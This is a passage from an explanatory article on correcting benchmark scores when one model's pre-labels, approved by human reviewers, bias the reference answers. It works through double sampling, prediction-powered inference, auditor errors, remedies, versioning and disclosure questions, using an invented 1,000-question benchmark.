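
### Other models' scores

The team can correct any model's score with a blind re-labelled sample like the one described earlier. It treats the new labels for, say, 200 random questions as correct and marks the model's answers against both the published and new labels. The change for each question is +1 if the answer matches only the new label, −1 if it matches only the published label, and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is the model's score on the full benchmark plus the average change.

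In the invented benchmark, 51 of B's right answers count as wrong under the published labels, and 15 of its wrong answers count as right. A sample of 200 would contain about ten of the first kind and three of the second. The expected change in B's score is (51 − 15)/1,000, or 3.6 points, which brings it from 76.4% back to 80%.

The correction is fairly precise because the two marks are the same on 93% of the questions. The variance of the change is 0.051 + 0.015 − 0.036², or about 0.065, and the standard error with 200 questions is √(0.065/200), or 1.8 points. If the team scored B on the 200 new labels alone, the variance would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the standard error 2.8 points. It would need about 500 new labels to match the precision of the combined method. (All these standard errors would be about a tenth smaller if they allowed for the sample being a fifth of the benchmark.)

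The advantage is smaller when the team compares two models. A's corrected lead over B is zero on average, with a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 from the new labels alone. An approved error often raises A's score and lowers B's, so the change in A's lead varies more than the change in either score. A sample of 200 is large enough to show that most of the 7.2-point lead is probably bias, but too small to rank models two points apart. Reducing the standard error to one point would require new labels for about 570 of the 1,000 questions.

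The sample is also better than the formula for correcting A's own score. Adding the average change gives A a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 when *u* and *o* are estimated from the same 200 questions for use in the formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that adding the average change has the smaller variance in large samples. The formula is therefore mainly useful when the rates come from planted errors.

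### From double sampling to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this design double sampling or two-phase sampling. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein, who combined a cheap but fallible classification of many items with an exact classification of some of them. He also worked out how to divide a budget between the two.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to scientific data in which a machine-learning model has predicted most of the values. The method averages the predictions, then subtracts their average error on a smaller set with known values. In a benchmark, the marks based on the published labels take the place of the predictions. For simple averages, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It requires no theory of how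 the errors arose, so it works whether the wrong labels came from A, a careless reviewer or a typing mistake.

The method requires a representative sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes the usual condition that researchers know each item's chance of selection. These chances may differ if the team weights the results accordingly. Suppose it re-labels 100 of the 836 answers that reviewers approved and 100 of the 164 they changed. Each re-labelled answer represents about 8.4 questions if reviewers had approved it and about 1.6 if they had changed it. Without these weights, A's corrected score would rise to 87.3%, further from the truth than the original 83.6%. Begg and Greenes described this problem in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors often confirm only some of the results.

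The new labels must also stay separate from the published ones until the team has calculated the correction. If the team replaces the published labels on the 200 sampled questions before comparing the two sets, it will find no errors and conclude that the other 800 questions need no correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) warns about a related mistake called double-dipping, in which researchers use the same data to train a model and to measure its errors. It adds that researchers must justify these conditions through the study's design, because statistical tests can't confirm them.

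A refined version, PPI++, gives the cheap measurements less weight when they are less informative. For B it would reduce the standard error only from 1.8 to about 1.7 points. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the cheap measurements when there are very few new labels. For normally distributed data, it does better only if the correlation between the two measurements is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 new labels and 0.07 for 200. Benchmark marks are not normally distributed, but B's marks under the old and new labels have a correlation of about 0.8, far above either threshold. Teams can plan sample sizes with the R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

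### When the auditors are wrong

These calculations assume that the new labels are correct. If the auditors get 5% of the questions wrong in ways that no model repeats, the corrected scores of A and B will both be about 76% instead of 80%. A larger sample would make this wrong figure look more precise. The comparison between A and B would still be valid, because both scores would fall by about the same amount.

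Errors that the auditors share with A are worse. Suppose the auditors give A's answer on a tenth of the questions that A gets wrong, perhaps because the guidelines contain the same misunderstanding. The corrected scores would be 82% for A and 79.5% for B, so A would keep a 2.5-point lead that the correction was meant to remove.

A team can test its auditors on questions with known answers and adjust for their errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues conclude that one human label per item is generally not enough to recover a model's accuracy if the team knows nothing about the auditors' reliability. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) offers the alternative of classifying items more than once with an imperfect classifier when no perfect one is available. For a benchmark, repeated classification has the same weakness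 as the latent-class methods described earlier.

### Choosing a remedy

The table shows the expected scores under several remedies, assuming the team has correct new labels for 200 random questions. Both models have a true accuracy of 80%.

| Remedy | A's score | B's score | Further labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 83.6% | 76.4% | None |
| Repair the errors found in the sample | 82.9% | 77.1% | None |
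| Publish corrected scores with a range | 80% ± 4 | 80% ± 3.5 | None |
| Repair every wrong label | 80% | 80% | 80 hours |
| Drop every question with a wrong label | 84.7% | 81.8% | 80 hours |
| Drop every question where the label matches A's answer | 0% | 42.7% | None |

**Repairing the labels** is the best remedy if the benchmark will be in use for years or has to distinguish between close competitors. The repair has to cover the whole benchmark, because the sample contains only about 17 of the 84 errors, and repairing only those leaves A 5.8 points ahead.

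Dropping the faulty questions instead of correcting their labels favours A, even when every remaining label is right. A gets 60 of the 84 dropped questions wrong and B gets 33 wrong, so dropping them removes more of A's failures than B's. Removing a question makes sense if it has no right answer, as with the 56 items that Philippov and colleagues removed from their word-sense benchmark. Otherwise, the team should correct the label and keep the question. Dropping every question on which the label matches A's answer uses A as a filter and leaves A with a score of zero.

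A team can also **leave out the pre-labelling model's score**. This takes no extra work and removes the most obvious conflict, but the labels still favour models that resemble A. For example, a model closely related to A that is also right on 80% of the questions and repeats A's answer on three quarters of A's errors would score 80.8% and beat B by more than four points. If A is one of the leading models, users also lose a result they probably wanted.

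Publishing a range is often the most practical choice for a benchmark that already has many users. It is enough when the differences of interest are much larger than the range. The team should give a range for each score and for each important lead one model has over another, because combining the ranges of two scores ignores how the same labels affect both models.

The range in the table is meaningful only if the checked questions were chosen at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues calculate what can be concluded from checked answers without assuming anything about the unchecked ones. If B is right on 160 of 200 checked questions, it could be right on anywhere from 160 to 960 of the full 1,000, so its accuracy is between 16% and 96%, a much wider range than the one in the table.

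**Withdrawing a benchmark** is reasonable when repairing it would take more work than building a new one, or when wrong labels are only one of several faults. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark for classifying scanned documents. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, and about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data. The effects of these faults do not add up, so subtracting a separate amount for each would not correct a published score. One reported score of 98.8% is possible only if the model reproduces most of the wrong labels. The audit measures accuracy again with all the faults fixed together, and a team has to weigh that kind of work against building a new benchmark.

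### Why every model needs a new score

Once a team repairs its labels, scores from before and after the repair are not comparable. Suppose a new model, E, answers 82% of the questions correctly and scores 82% on the repaired benchmark. If the leaderboard still lists A's old score of 83.6%, A appears better than E, although A answers only 80% correctly.

Adding a constant to every old score would not fix this, because the correction lowers A's score by 3.6 points and raises B's by the same amount. Philippov and colleagues report that frontier language models gained ten points over successive corrections to their benchmark, while older systems gained barely one point from the team's own round of corrections.

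A score can change little even when many individual marks change. Guo re-scored the best of 103 image classifiers on a set of images with corrected labels, and its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit on 26% of the images it had failed and lost it on 13% of those it had passed, so about 18% of its marks changed. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

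Corrections can also overturn findings based on a benchmark. "Effective robustness" measures how much better a model does on unusual images than its accuracy on ordinary ones predicts. For 22 models trained on images and text, Guo found that correcting the answers in ImageNet-Hard moved this figure from −3.7 points to +2.1, so models that had seemed less robust than expected now seemed more robust.

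A repaired benchmark needs a new version number, and the team should report every score with the version it belongs to. Re-scoring takes little work if the team has kept each model's answers, because the team only has to compare them with the new labels. If the answers are lost and a model is no longer available, its old score should stay with the old version. The team should also keep the old labels, so that others can check which label changes changed the scores.

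### What to disclose

Existing documentation standards cover some of the necessary information. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used template by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks how the creators obtained the data, whether they validated any values that a model inferred, and what errors they know of. Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, has optional fields for the annotation process, the number of annotations per item and the software used for automatic annotation. A benchmark team could complete both by naming model A and stating that experts had validated its answers. Neither has a specific question or field for whether the experts saw A's answers first, or how many known errors they missed.

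Guidance on model judges comes closer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting a score without a confidence interval. Fiedler recommends reporting how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones for each model it judges. The same figure for human reviewers is 1 − *o* − *u*, or 0.67 in the invented benchmark.

Five questions would fill the gap for pre-labelled benchmarks. The answers below are for the invented benchmark after an audit.

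| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which model proposed the labels? | Model A, March version, for all 1,000 questions |
| Who saw its proposals? | Every reviewer and the adjudicator |
| What share of the labels did someone check blind? | 20%: 200 questions chosen at random |
| How often did reviewers miss known errors? | 30 of 100 planted errors (95% range 21–39%); they also changed 3 of 100 right answers |
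| Who measured that? | Two accountants from outside the team, who got 48 of 50 control questions right |

The team should also report the corrected scores, their ranges and the label version, and release the pre-labels and edit logs if it can. If the reference answers are secret, an outside auditor can hold these files instead, because most of the pre-labels are correct and publishing them would reveal the answers.

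Readers judging another team's benchmark can ask the same five questions. They can't answer them from a claim of "two independent experts" or "97% agreement", and a blind check of disputed labels doesn't count as a check of a random share. If the team measured its own reviewers, readers should ask whether the people who did the measuring had seen the pre-labels.

If nobody checked labels blind, the benchmark may still be accurate, but readers have no basis for correcting its scores. The earlier rule for equally accurate models gives a rough idea of the possible bias. For example, if two models differ on 10% of the questions and reviewers may have approved 30% of the wrong pre-labels, the labels alone could explain a lead of about three points for the pre-labelling model.
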